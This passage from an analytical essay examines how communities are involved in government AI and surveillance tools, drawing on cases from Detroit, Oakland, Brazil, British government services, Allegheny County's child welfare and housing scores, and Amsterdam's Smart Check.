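The opponents did win a 2021 ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before Detroit's police can use new surveillance technology. But the police can go ahead without the council's approval in "exigent circumstances", and they decide what those are. Petty objected that the clause "offers consistent opportunities to negate the policy". (Pandey and Saxena's introduction places the clause in Oakland's ordinance, but Petty's objection is plainly about Detroit.) This part of the case fits the argument better, because officials turned a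 demand for a firm veto into a law that the police can get around.

Petty also called herself "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. Pandey and Saxena, drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, argue that repeatedly asking people for testimony and never responding to it harms them, whatever happens with the tool. The idea is plausible, but Petty's remark is one person's experience, and campaigners who are never consulted get tired too.

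### Oakland

Opponents of surveillance in Oakland got a law passed before the city made most of the purchases they wanted to influence. After a campaign against a surveillance hub at the Port of Oakland, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, amended in 2021, city departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Departments then report on the technology every year.

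The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups promote such laws under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Pandey and Saxena count 25 places that had one by 2021. Saxena and colleagues put the number at 20 or more and write that the laws have slowed police purchases.

Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's better result to four conditions:

- a power to refuse, which the city wrote into law before any particular proposal came up
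- a review body outside the department under review
- a burden of proof that falls on the department
- a review every year after approval

Allegheny County officials listed their meetings as something they had produced, while a department in Oakland must go through the commission before it can get anything approved. According to MuckRock, Oakland had also banned its departments from using facial recognition by 2019, a year before Detroit extended its contract.

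The commission was still weak. Its nine members were volunteers, with no full-time staff to follow up on requests for documents. In 2021 the group Secure Justice went to court, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the problem in Oakland had shifted from whether officials would acknowledge opposition to whether they would obey the law.

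More recent events show a bigger weakness. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a police plan to expand a network of licence plate readers made by the company Flock Safety. Two members then resigned in protest at what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, the Bay Area news site Local News Matters reported. Two of the commission's nine seats were already vacant, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September.

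In November a council committee declined to pass the plan after about 200 people signed up to speak. Brian Hofer, the commission's former chair and one of the two who had resigned, sued the city that week over the police department's conduct, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) reported that the full council approved the expansion anyway in December. The vote was 7–1, according to the company's own account, Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025).

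Under Oakland's law, the council holds the binding power, although Pandey and Saxena describe the law as giving the community "a binding no". The commission can insist that the council consider its advice, but the council can then reject it. On Arnstein's ladder, this is a strong form of advice but falls short of partnership. The commission is independent of the police but not of the city, since its seats represent the mayor and the council's districts.

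The law did make the police defend their plan in public before three bodies. The commission has also continued its yearly checks. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in June five members reviewed the police's 2025 plate-reader report.

### What would count against the argument

Pandey and Saxena studied documents to learn what officials do with people's views after recording them. Documents can show that a report left out an objection, but not that the omission affected the decision. To show that, a researcher would have to trace an objection from the meeting to the decision-makers and find that they never heard it or heard a weaker version. Minutes, emails and interviews with councillors might provide that evidence.

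The choice of cases also limits the argument. Pandey and Saxena picked three that differ from one another, which is a reasonable way to explore how something works but not to measure how often it happens. Only Oakland partly escaped the trap, and because it had all four conditions as well as an experienced local privacy group and legal expertise, we can't tell which of these mattered.

They say their theory would be wrong if even one well-designed participatory process gave a community "genuine" accountability over a working government AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. But a defender of the theory could always reply that a counter-example wasn't "genuine" enough. Their treatment of Oakland raises the same worry. They count its successes as an escape from the trap and its failures as the trap reappearing elsewhere, so it's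 hard to think of anything Oakland could have done that would count against the theory.

A fairer test would compare places that have these ordinances with similar places that don't. Researchers would list the projects that residents had tried to stop, then count how many the city dropped, changed or approved. Contracts with Flock could provide some cases. By November 2025, eight American cities had paused or cancelled theirs since the summer, according to Oakland North, while the company had signed 800 contracts that year. Pandey and Saxena's argument would be stronger if most of the eight had an ordinance, and weaker if most had none and acted because residents complained, since that would show that ordinary political pressure can achieve some of what they think requires legal authority.

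Part of the trap also looks easier to escape than they suggest. An agency could add "Should we use this tool at all?" to its form. Pandey and Saxena themselves recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a tool, and users of the Situate AI Guidebook have to report the main arguments against going ahead. These steps would put objections on record, but the agency could still read them and go ahead.

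### When an elected council disagrees

The six councillors who voted for Detroit's contract could say that residents had elected them to make such decisions. The thirty people who spoke at the hearing were unelected and a tiny fraction of the city's more than 600,000 residents. Victims of crime are also affected, and those who wanted the software may have been at work during the hearing.

Birhane and colleagues favour participation but accept much of this. They write that participatory exercises can't replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force, as in policing. They add that invitations to take part never reach everyone and tend to miss people who are worst off, read poorly or have no time to spare.

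The affected people in Oakland disagreed, with residents at the November meeting split between safety and civil liberties, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. Flock names Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, among its supporters. The company has an interest in claiming this support, but it does not seem to have invented it. If the commission had held a veto, four volunteers could have blocked a plan that seven elected councillors wanted.

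The reply works well for decisions that elected bodies make themselves, but officials would choose the benefits assistant and would set most of its requirements in a tender that no elected member reads. Sharing that decision with claimants would take power from officials, not from the legislature. An elected body can also choose to share its own power by law, as Oakland's did in a limited way, and can take it back later.

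Elections also protect some affected people poorly. Children in the welfare system can't vote, and neither can most asylum seekers. Politicians may never lose a seat over a tool that wrongly refuses a few thousand disability claims. Pandey and Saxena go further and argue that people whom the state mainly watches and disciplines don't deal with it as equal citizens, so treating their attendance at a hearing as consent is misleading.

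A power to delay would meet some of the concerns on both sides. A legislature could, for example, set up a panel of claimants for the benefits assistant, chosen by lot to address the complaint that only the committed turn up. The panel could hold up the launch until the head of the agency had answered its objections in public, but the legislature could overrule the panel by a vote. The agency would have to pay the members and give them independent advice, or the panel would end up like Oakland's nine volunteers. If the assistant works, though, a delay would make the people at the back of the queue wait longer for their money.

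## Can people say what they need before the tool exists?

Whether officials or claimants have the last word on a tool, somebody has to say what it should do, and buyers usually try to do this before the tool exists. In the six phases into which Abbasi and colleagues divide a purchase, the buyer writes the requirements into the tender in the second phase and looks at suppliers' demonstrations and prototypes in the third. That order suits people who already know what they want, but some evidence suggests that many people find out only when they see what a tool produces. If so, even careful tenders and interviews could fail, because they ask people to describe what they want before they know it.

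### A classifier for 60,000 proposals

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how requirements for a government AI tool came about, reconstructing events in Brazil between January 2025 and March 2026. Citizens there can post proposals about federal plans on a national participation platform, and ministries must read and answer them. Citizens have posted more than 60,000 since 2023, too many for officials to read. The team that runs the platform began building a classifier to sort the proposals by theme, so that ministry managers could report on them and reply, and the platform could recommend proposals to citizens.

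Ferreira and colleagues gathered 43 project documents, including task tickets, code changes, presentations and meeting notes, and looked for every condition the classifier had to meet before people would accept it, connect it to the platform or use it. They then interviewed six people, for between 48 and 92 minutes each, and asked them to confirm or correct episodes from the reconstructed history. The documents yielded 95 separate requirements and criteria. The researchers counted an item as formally recorded if a ticket or meeting note stated it explicitly. Even by this lenient standard, only 38 of the 95 were formally recorded.

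| Type | What it states | Found | Formally recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | What the classifier must do | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirements | How it must work, for example on what hardware | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance criteria | When an output or a piece of work is acceptable | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria | How to assess the classifier | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria | What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |

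Nobody had formally recorded any criteria for whether the project was worth doing. The interviews also revealed 14 requirements and seven criteria beyond the 95.

### How the team got its categories

The team needed a list of themes to sort proposals. It first tried software that groups similar texts, but realised that the resulting themes could put "a very large cognitive load" on managers. Meanwhile, the government body in charge of participation, the team and the platform's moderators passed a draft list of categories back and forth. The list seemed nearly finished, but the team's coordinator recalled that the response was "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view."

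The team then adopted the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government, a set of subject terms that the whole federal administration uses. Managers knew the terms, the vocabulary applied to any agency, and the team could cite an official source when asked where the themes came from. The team added some missing policy terms and trained a new model on proposals that people had already labelled.

This settled whose list to use, but not whether the list was any good. The former director of the government body said it had suggested the vocabulary only as "the best parameterized one available at that moment", and complained that it was "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". The team also limited the classifier to two categories per proposal, although one engineer said a proposal could belong to three or four. A hypothetical proposal about women being followed home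 from a bus stop, for example, could come under transport, policing, street lighting or women's policy. None of the six interviewees described checking the categories with the people who had written the proposals.

### Endorsed but never sponsored

The work plan the team had agreed with the government did not mention AI. The team proposed the AI projects itself, and the director said the government body "just gave the OK". The director added that outsiders expected the platform to have AI, as "almost a certificate that you are riding the wave".

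Ferreira and colleagues call this endorsement without sponsorship. An endorser approves a project, while a sponsor keeps working for it by setting priorities and removing obstacles. The classifier needed a sponsor because a state-owned company hosted the platform, and its production servers had no GPUs, the chips the team had used to develop the model. The team spent a long time negotiating for GPUs and had to make the model run on ordinary processors. By contrast, a WhatsApp feature reportedly got its contract quickly after a new administration made it a "top priority". That comparison comes from the team's coordinator, who had an interest in blaming politics.

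Nobody set a threshold for accepting the classifier either. One team member had hoped for "a high hit rate". Subject experts looked at a sample and judged it "still very far off", without saying how far. The team could calculate a technical accuracy score, but the people who had to approve the tool couldn't tell what the score meant for them. They also had to judge whether the classifier was "mature enough" to go live without embarrassing the platform.

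Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that anyone checked whether the classifier helped managers, or that the final version went live. Such a check is possible. In Britain, 125 reviewers assessed how Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme, had sorted more than 85,000 responses about disability benefits. They left its suggested themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, according to *Insights*, where the government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) lists its evaluations. But a review took only 19 seconds, so some reviewers may have accepted a theme without much thought.

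### Unwritten, unasked or unknowable

Ferreira and colleagues give two partly conflicting explanations for the missing requirements. They write that the requirements existed but nobody wrote them down, which better note-taking would fix. They also conclude that most requirements emerged from experiments, model outputs and the work of connecting the classifier to other systems, in which case there was little to write down at the start.

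Several of the team's surprises look avoidable. The hosting company could have told the team about the missing GPUs. The platform's developers expected three categories with a score for each and received one category with three scores, a mix-up that a one-page specification would have prevented. During an interview, the director looked at a table of results and asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" The director also said that people had discussed multiple tags before, so somebody had stated that need and it got lost.

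The rejected list is better evidence that people recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. But people could have rejected the list without a working model. A researcher could have tested the categories by asking a few managers to sort fifty printed proposals. Seeing the software's output seems to have been necessary for identifying only some needs, such as a manageable number of themes.

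A simpler reason why nobody could say what the classifier had to achieve may be that officials hadn't asked for it. They agreed that they had too many proposals to read, but AI was the team's idea, and one team member said the platform "doesn't need AI to work". People will struggle to specify a tool they never asked for, whether it comes from their own technical team or a supplier.

The study has limits besides covering only one project. Ferreira was an engineer on the AI team throughout, conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis, though the second author reviewed all the coding. Only one of the six interviewees came from the government side. The researchers interviewed no citizens or ministry managers, the people the classifier was meant to serve. The documents came from the technical team and would not include requirements that officials wrote down elsewhere, so the true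 share of recorded requirements could be higher than 40 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues also describe no interviews with managers before the modelling began, so we can't tell from this case what such interviews would have missed.

### Before and after seeing the output

Studies of how people judge language models come closer to a direct test. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) asked nine developers to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. One developer said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The developers needed criteria to grade the model's outputs, but they discovered many of them by grading.

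Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Sometimes the developers were learning, as when one noticed a new kind of error and wanted a check for it, but others seem to have relaxed their standards. Two developers first required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that fell short, they decided that most would do. An agency that relaxed its requirements in this way would be fitting them to the tool's faults.

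In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. Each participant read a request to a language model, such as one for advice on Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers and added or changed criteria.

On average, people wrote about as many criteria after seeing the answers as before. The experts could say a lot in advance. Dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein before they had read any answers. But they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen some, and then averaged about four each. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet only after a model had recommended it.

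Seeing the answers also led people to ask for things the answers contained. Experts who had shown little interest in layout began to ask for features such as bulleted lists, which some of the answers had. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is learning or "overfitting", where people adjust their standards to the examples in front of them. Their results don't show which it is. The experiment also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing any answers, so some of the later criteria may have come from having more time.

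### A team that set its targets first

In England, the team behind Extract wrote measurable criteria before it built anything. The tool turns old planning maps and documents into digital records, such as the boundaries of conservation areas. The housing ministry and i.AI agreed on targets for the accuracy of text, dates, shapes and locations. The prototype beat all of them within 12 weeks, according to boringmagi.cc (2026), the website of the consultancy that led the early work. Ninety per cent of the shapes it traced closely matched those that people had drawn.

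Eight users from seven local authorities then tried the tool. Many redrew the shapes themselves, so the team added editing tools. One user asked how easily the data would transfer to the council's other systems. Users also suggested that mapping specialists could leave the conversion to colleagues and only check the results, a benefit the team had not anticipated. The accuracy targets covered none of these needs. MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2026), the housing ministry's own account, reports that real progress came when the team went to the authorities and worked alongside their staff.

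In May 2026, after research with more than 30 authorities, i.AI concluded that Extract often produced a good draft but was not suitable as an automated solution. It estimated that the tool could cut the total time spent creating records by about half.

The targets were still worth setting, because they let the team establish early on that the technology was good enough to show to users. The Brazilian team never had such a test, but Extract's team had an easier job. It knew that drawing one boundary by hand took an hour or two, and it could compare the tool's boundary with one drawn by a person, whereas a proposal about a dark bus stop has no correct theme until somebody decides what the themes are for.

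### What changes for interviews

All this weakens the case for interviewing people once, writing down their needs and then building. Interviews are still useful, since much of what went wrong in Brazil involved information that someone already had, but they need to continue once there is something to look at. If people's standards drift towards whatever they see, the interviewer should ask about past cases before showing examples.

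In the invented example of the benefits assistant, the caseworker would first describe the claim that had the consultant's letter on page 87. The interviewer would write down what she needed before showing her three summaries of a similar file, including one with a serious omission. Anything she added after seeing them would go on a separate list, so the team could ask whether she needed each addition or just found one summary appealing.

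Someone also has to record requirements as they come up. Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a "requirement revealed" field to every experiment report. An entry for the assistant might read, "Two caseworkers could not tell a blank page from an unreadable one, so the summary must list unreadable pages." Such an entry takes a minute to write, whereas Ferreira and colleagues had to reconstruct 57 unrecorded items from old files.

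They also recommend naming an owner for the categories before modelling starts. The benefits assistant would need one too, because if it must report medical evidence that contradicts the claim form, somebody has to decide whether a physiotherapist's letter counts as medical evidence. Caseworkers may disagree, and without an owner the programmer will decide. But an owner can also choose whatever suits the administration, as happened with the Brazilian vocabulary. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want a channel for the people who supply the input, in this case claimants.

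The agency and its experts should agree early on a sample of cases to review, a pass mark and a plan for checking whether the tool helps in practice. The pass mark can change as people learn more. But the developers in Shankar's study relaxed their criteria after seeing what the model could do, so the owner should have to give a written reason for lowering it, and the supplier should have no say in that decision.

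All this is hard to fit into a tender that fixes every requirement in advance. When the housing ministry bought an AI tool to help planning officers with applications for extensions and conservatories, it instead required bidders to build a working prototype, which planners helped assess, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). Google DeepMind and the AI company Faculty won. Three local authorities began testing the tool in May 2026, and the ministry expects it to "change significantly". A contract for such a tool can specify what the buyer already knows, such as the records the tool must keep and an officer's power to overrule it, and leave the rest until officers have used it. The ministry's account does not mention any residents among the testers.

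### Faster prototypes

AI has also made it quicker to build something people can react to. Designers working with Britain's Department for Education have used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to build trial versions of web services "with good results", according to dxw's *Prototyping public services with AI – practical tips* (2025). HM Land Registry's *AI UCD prompts and scripts* gives other teams instructions that help AI assistants write prototypes in the government's house style.

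A prototype of an AI tool, though, has to produce real output. A team at the Government Digital Service built a careers adviser for young people and wanted to know, among other things, how chatty it should be. Rodger writes in *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* that they used working code because drawings of screens are "never sufficient". Her colleagues also made a "Playground" in which designers can change how a chatbot behaves without writing code. Kowalczyk explains in *Exploring AI as a design material* that it helps designers see where conversations break down and what new questions come up.

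But AI also lets a team build the wrong thing faster. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), based on interviews with 22 people who design and develop products, found that AI sped up prototyping but that the push for efficiency could conflict with careful thought about what the design was for. dxw's *Prototyping public services with AI – the designer's new role* (2025) adds from practice that AI can produce variations quickly but may not be good at finding out what users prefer and why. A team could show caseworkers ten versions of a summary in one day and never learn that the caseworkers would rather have a search box.

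### Chatbots that arrive before their uses

A department can also avoid the question by giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot, such as Britain's Redbox. DSIT's *Redbox*, the official record of the tool, describes an assistant that civil servants can use for daily work, including summarising and redrafting documents. Its makers did not have to know in advance which documents it would be given or what a good summary would contain.

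The Department for Business and Trade got its version running within a month in 2024. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how two years of use changed it. Staff now choose from a menu of tools for particular jobs instead of starting with a blank chat box. One tool checks draft submissions to ministers, and another finds information about companies in internal databases. The team also added references to the exact page of a source, because officials have to answer for any AI summary they put into a submission. Dennen and Chernbumroong conclude that "the most valuable government AI applications aren't the most general ones".

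In this case the general tool only postponed setting the requirements. The delay helped because the department learned from staff doing real work instead of guessing. But until the specialised tools arrived, each official had to decide what counted as a good answer. The evidence is thin, since Dennen and Chernbumroong are describing their own department's product and quote one satisfied user.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has used a chatbot to learn about the public in a similar way. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the pilots as among its largest user research exercises. The record shows what people ask once they have a chatbot, but it includes no questions from people who would never use one.

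When officials use a general chatbot, requirements beyond security and record-keeping may be unnecessary, but only where users can spot the errors that matter. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can see at once whether the result is any good, and little harm follows if it isn't. But a caseworker who pastes in a claimant's file can't see what the summary has left out. She is using the chatbot as a benefits assistant, and nobody has tested whether it would find the letter on page 87. Under M-25-21, the duties for high-impact AI depend on how an agency uses the output, so her use could trigger them before any manager knows about it.

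### A study that would settle it

A department about to build a summariser could test much of this. It could recruit 90 caseworkers and 90 claimants and divide each set at random into three groups. The first group would spend 90 minutes in interviews about past claims and see no output. The second would spend 45 minutes on the same kind of interview and 45 minutes looking at summaries from a prototype. The third would do the same with a prototype that had a different layout and made different mistakes. Giving everyone the same amount of time would avoid the main weakness in the experiment by Szymanski and colleagues.

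The department would build and test the tool using all three groups' requirements. After a year, independent reviewers would list every serious fault that appeared in testing or in use. They would have to read a random sample of files in full to catch omissions that nobody had reported. They would then count how many of the faults each group had foreseen, without knowing which group had written which requirements.

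If the first group foresaw nearly as many as the others, buyers could safely write most requirements into the tender. If it foresaw far fewer, buyers would have to leave more of the contract open until people had seen the tool work. If the second and third groups mostly asked for whatever their own prototype did, that would suggest the prototypes had shaped their requirements more than revealed their needs. The department would then have to repeat the study with something like the Brazilian classifier, because people may be able to foresee a missing letter but not how they would want 60,000 proposals sorted.

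## Does involving people change the tool or its results?

Caseworkers and claimants can give an agency many good suggestions without affecting the tool. Involving them may also lead the agency to change the design, make the tool work better, or lead the agency to stop the project, but one of these doesn't guarantee another. Suppose, in the invented example, caseworkers persuade the benefits agency to make its assistant list the pages it can't read. That changes the design, but the assistant works better only if fewer people then lose benefits they are entitled to. Caseworkers might ignore the list, or spend so long on blank pages that they miss something else. If the agency drops the assistant, it will go on deciding claims in the old way, which may be worse.

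### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone phones the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener gathers information about the family and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. Since August 2016, both have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that academics built for the county. State rules require an immediate investigation of the most serious allegations, so the score matters for the rest, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

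The first version used more than 100 facts about each child, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). These facts came from 21 sources, including child protection records, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health treatment. The model estimated two risks: that a judge would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. It turned each risk into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score for any child in the case. The county left race out because including it didn't make the score more accurate, but acknowledged that other facts, such as a criminal record, are correlated with race.

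A very high placement score counted as a "mandatory" reason to investigate, but supervisors could overrule it and often did. Under the first version, the county investigated only 61 per cent of these cases. The county introduced the second version in December 2018, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019). This version predicts only foster care placement.

The county held six meetings about the project. Three early ones were for outside stakeholders and funders, and the other three were open community meetings, to which the county invited over 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. Officials write that feedback from the community meetings "has influenced the project throughout its development", but they give no example alongside that claim.

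The word "community" leaves it unclear who took part. Pandey and Saxena, whose "legibility trap" rests partly on these documents, argue that it refers to professionals and leaves out the families the tool scores. They cite the stakeholders listed in Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a county-commissioned evaluation. These were the department's own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. But the list covers the people the consultants interviewed, not those who attended the meetings. Parents may have come to an open meeting or spoken through an advocacy group. The documents give the number of meetings and invited groups but record no family taking part, so it remains unclear whether any did.

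The meetings also seem to have been more like briefings than consultations. One topic was whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and the presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. According to Hornby Zeller Associates, outsiders who attended generally called the presentations "encouraging" and "informative".

Call screeners, the tool's end users, had some influence after the launch. The consultants surveyed 18 of them in early 2017. Half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and 72 per cent said that a score occasionally looked wrong. Their main complaint was that the tool couldn't take account of a family's circumstances, such as already getting help and doing better. The county added a way for workers to report surprising scores. It built the second version partly in response to the evaluations and partly because some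 of the data sources had proved unstable. Users therefore helped change the design of Allegheny's tool, but there is no evidence that families changed anything.

### What affected families said

Brown and colleagues (2019) held design workshops with workers and community members, in partnership with an agency developing a risk model. They asked participants about scenarios involving particular design choices. As Pandey and Saxena describe the results, affected families challenged the scores' premise that poverty is a sign that a child is in danger. Pandey and Saxena found no official Allegheny document that mentions this objection, even to reject it.

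*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers thought that some proposed uses of such models would bring considerable benefits. A family might, for example, object to a score that triggers an investigation but still want one that gets them help sooner.

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the system, several of whom were both. Each workshop began with a ten-minute explanation of how the models work. After an hour of discussion, each participant wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the child welfare system.

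Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought made existing problems worse. They suggested using data to evaluate child welfare agencies and their workers, or to direct help to families before any maltreatment occurred. They also suggested a tool to advise teachers and others who must report suspected abuse on when not to report. Other suggestions needed little or no technology.

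The participants may have been more critical than most. Thirteen of the people recruited came through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. Few participants had been in foster care as children, and people who had might worry more about calls that an agency wrongly ignored. But surveys before and after the workshops showed no significant change in participants' views, so the researchers don't seem to have talked anyone into opposing the models.

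Both studies collected opinions, which comes before any change to a tool. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency, so their participants had a better chance of influencing a design. Participants in the later study could question the whole idea, but no agency had promised to consider their views.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues recount how a group of parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, organised against another algorithm and blocked it. The algorithm was meant to assess which children in the city were at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. This shows that affected people can stop a project by campaigning, which is different from an agency asking for their views and then deciding to stop.

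### What the workers knew

Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions Allegheny's workers made using the tool's scores with a hypothetical rule under which the county investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under that rule, but it was 9 points when workers made the decisions.

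The county then sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives both sets of figures, which cover only the cases in which workers had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
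|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, updated data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, updated data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, updated data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main result held up, but it looks less impressive given the last row, which shows that the gap was already only 7.8 points before the tool existed. Workers therefore did more to stop the tool from widening the county's racial disparity than to reduce that disparity. The tool's own gap also depends on the cutoff for investigation. If the county had investigated only the children in the "mandatory" group, the gap in the updated data would have been 11.7 points, still larger than the workers'.

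A smaller gap doesn't prove that workers made better decisions about individual children. In the original analysis, decisions by the tool alone were accurate for 51.0 per cent of children, and workers' decisions were accurate for 46.5 per cent. On the updated data, workers were slightly more accurate, at 50.4 per cent compared with 48.4 per cent for the tool, and the researchers no longer concluded that either was better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because workers weren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

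According to Pandey and Saxena's summary, workers narrowed the gap by looking at a family's whole situation and allowing for the model's limitations. This is good evidence that they knew things the score left out. But they used that knowledge after the launch, one call at a time, and the model stayed the same. An agency could reasonably conclude that it should let staff overrule the score, which it can do without consulting them on the design. Some of what they know might also be impossible to build into the model. A screener who hears that a grandmother has moved in to help can take that into account, but a model can't if no database records it.

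Two studies of how workers use scores support giving them this freedom, though neither tests whether involving them in the design helps. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, compared child protection workers' investigation rates with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced racial disparities among low-risk children, perhaps because the score led workers to judge low-risk Black children by the standard they applied to other low-risk children. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Wildeman used transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. The caseworkers didn't object to algorithms in principle, but they said the scores relied too much on the past and lacked context, much as Allegheny's screeners had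 said in 2017. A tool that addressed these complaints might have more influence on decisions, but Wildeman's study didn't test one.

The county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), conducted by Stanford researchers, compared the periods before and after the Allegheny tool's launch. The county investigated about the same share of children after the launch, but more of those it investigated turned out to need further help. The racial gap also narrowed among cases opened after an investigation. But individual screeners became no more consistent, and one measure of accuracy may have fallen slightly. These results suggest that the tool did some good compared with having no tool, but they can't show whether more consultation would have made it better or worse.

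The county still appears to use the tool. Its undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense and mentions that the department has advised other places on similar models. The page presents the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but in 2019 the county described the same tool as predicting foster care placement. Harm and placement differ because a judge may leave a child in a harmful home or remove one who would have been safe. Parents asked for their views on a score for "harm" might answer differently if they were told it predicted placement.

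### A housing score, explained in comic strips

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a tool used to decide who waits longest for housing. They don't name the county, but the reports they cite on the tool are from Allegheny County. The county had housing for fewer than half of its homeless people. It used to rank applicants with a questionnaire that included questions about exchanging sex for money and running drugs. Officials worried that the answers were unreliable and that the questions could retraumatise people, so they replaced the questionnaire with a model that uses government records.

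A worker presses a button, and the model estimates how likely three things are over the next year if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, at least one stay in a mental health hospital paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance), and at least one jail booking. It combines the three estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the person's place on the waiting lists.

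The researchers spoke individually to 21 people: four county workers who used the tool, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average. To make the tool understandable to people who knew nothing about AI or couldn't read well, the researchers drew eight short comic strips, each about one part of the tool's design. The strip about the model's predictions, for example, introduced the choice of what to predict and then left a panel blank for the participant's own ideas. The researchers then showed a few anonymous answers from other participants, and finally revealed the last panel, which explained what the county had done.

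One participant, a service provider, thought the three predictions measured costs to hospitals and jails more than harm to people. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then moves into a tent and stops going. That person would seem to be improving in the records, but is probably sicker. Others pointed out that free clinics don't keep the records the model needs, and that people avoid hospitals after being treated badly there. Another provider said a young woman newly alone on the street would score almost nothing, although she was in more danger than someone with years of experience there.

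County workers also had trouble correcting scores. They could run an alternative assessment based on a questionnaire, but one worker said "we're really not supposed to do that". That worker's supervisor said the developers had told him not to ask "what's in the sausage".

Participants didn't always agree. One service provider thought the model couldn't be fair if it ignored race, while a homeless Black participant thought race shouldn't matter.

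Kuo and colleagues report no change to the tool, and their study shows none of the three possible effects. After the sessions, some service providers contacted the county in the hope of improving the tool, a homeless participant planned to send in newer medical records, and a county worker decided to explain scores more openly. The study does show that the officials who doubted that ordinary people could usefully criticise an algorithm were wrong. People had more influence over the old questionnaire. A provider recalled discussing at least once a year whether to add questions, and said this ended when the model arrived.

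The criticisms are plausible, but nobody has tested them. The county could check some of them, for instance by having outreach workers look for people who have suddenly stopped using hospitals and record how ill they are. If many of these people are seriously ill but have low scores, the model needs a different measure of need.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than Allegheny. It consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates before launching a model, and changed the design in response. It eventually dropped the project, but not because the council asked it to.

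City officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications for likely errors or fraud. Caseworkers already did this by hand, and investigators found no wrongdoing in over half the applications they looked into. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a higher proportion of cases. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender or nationality.

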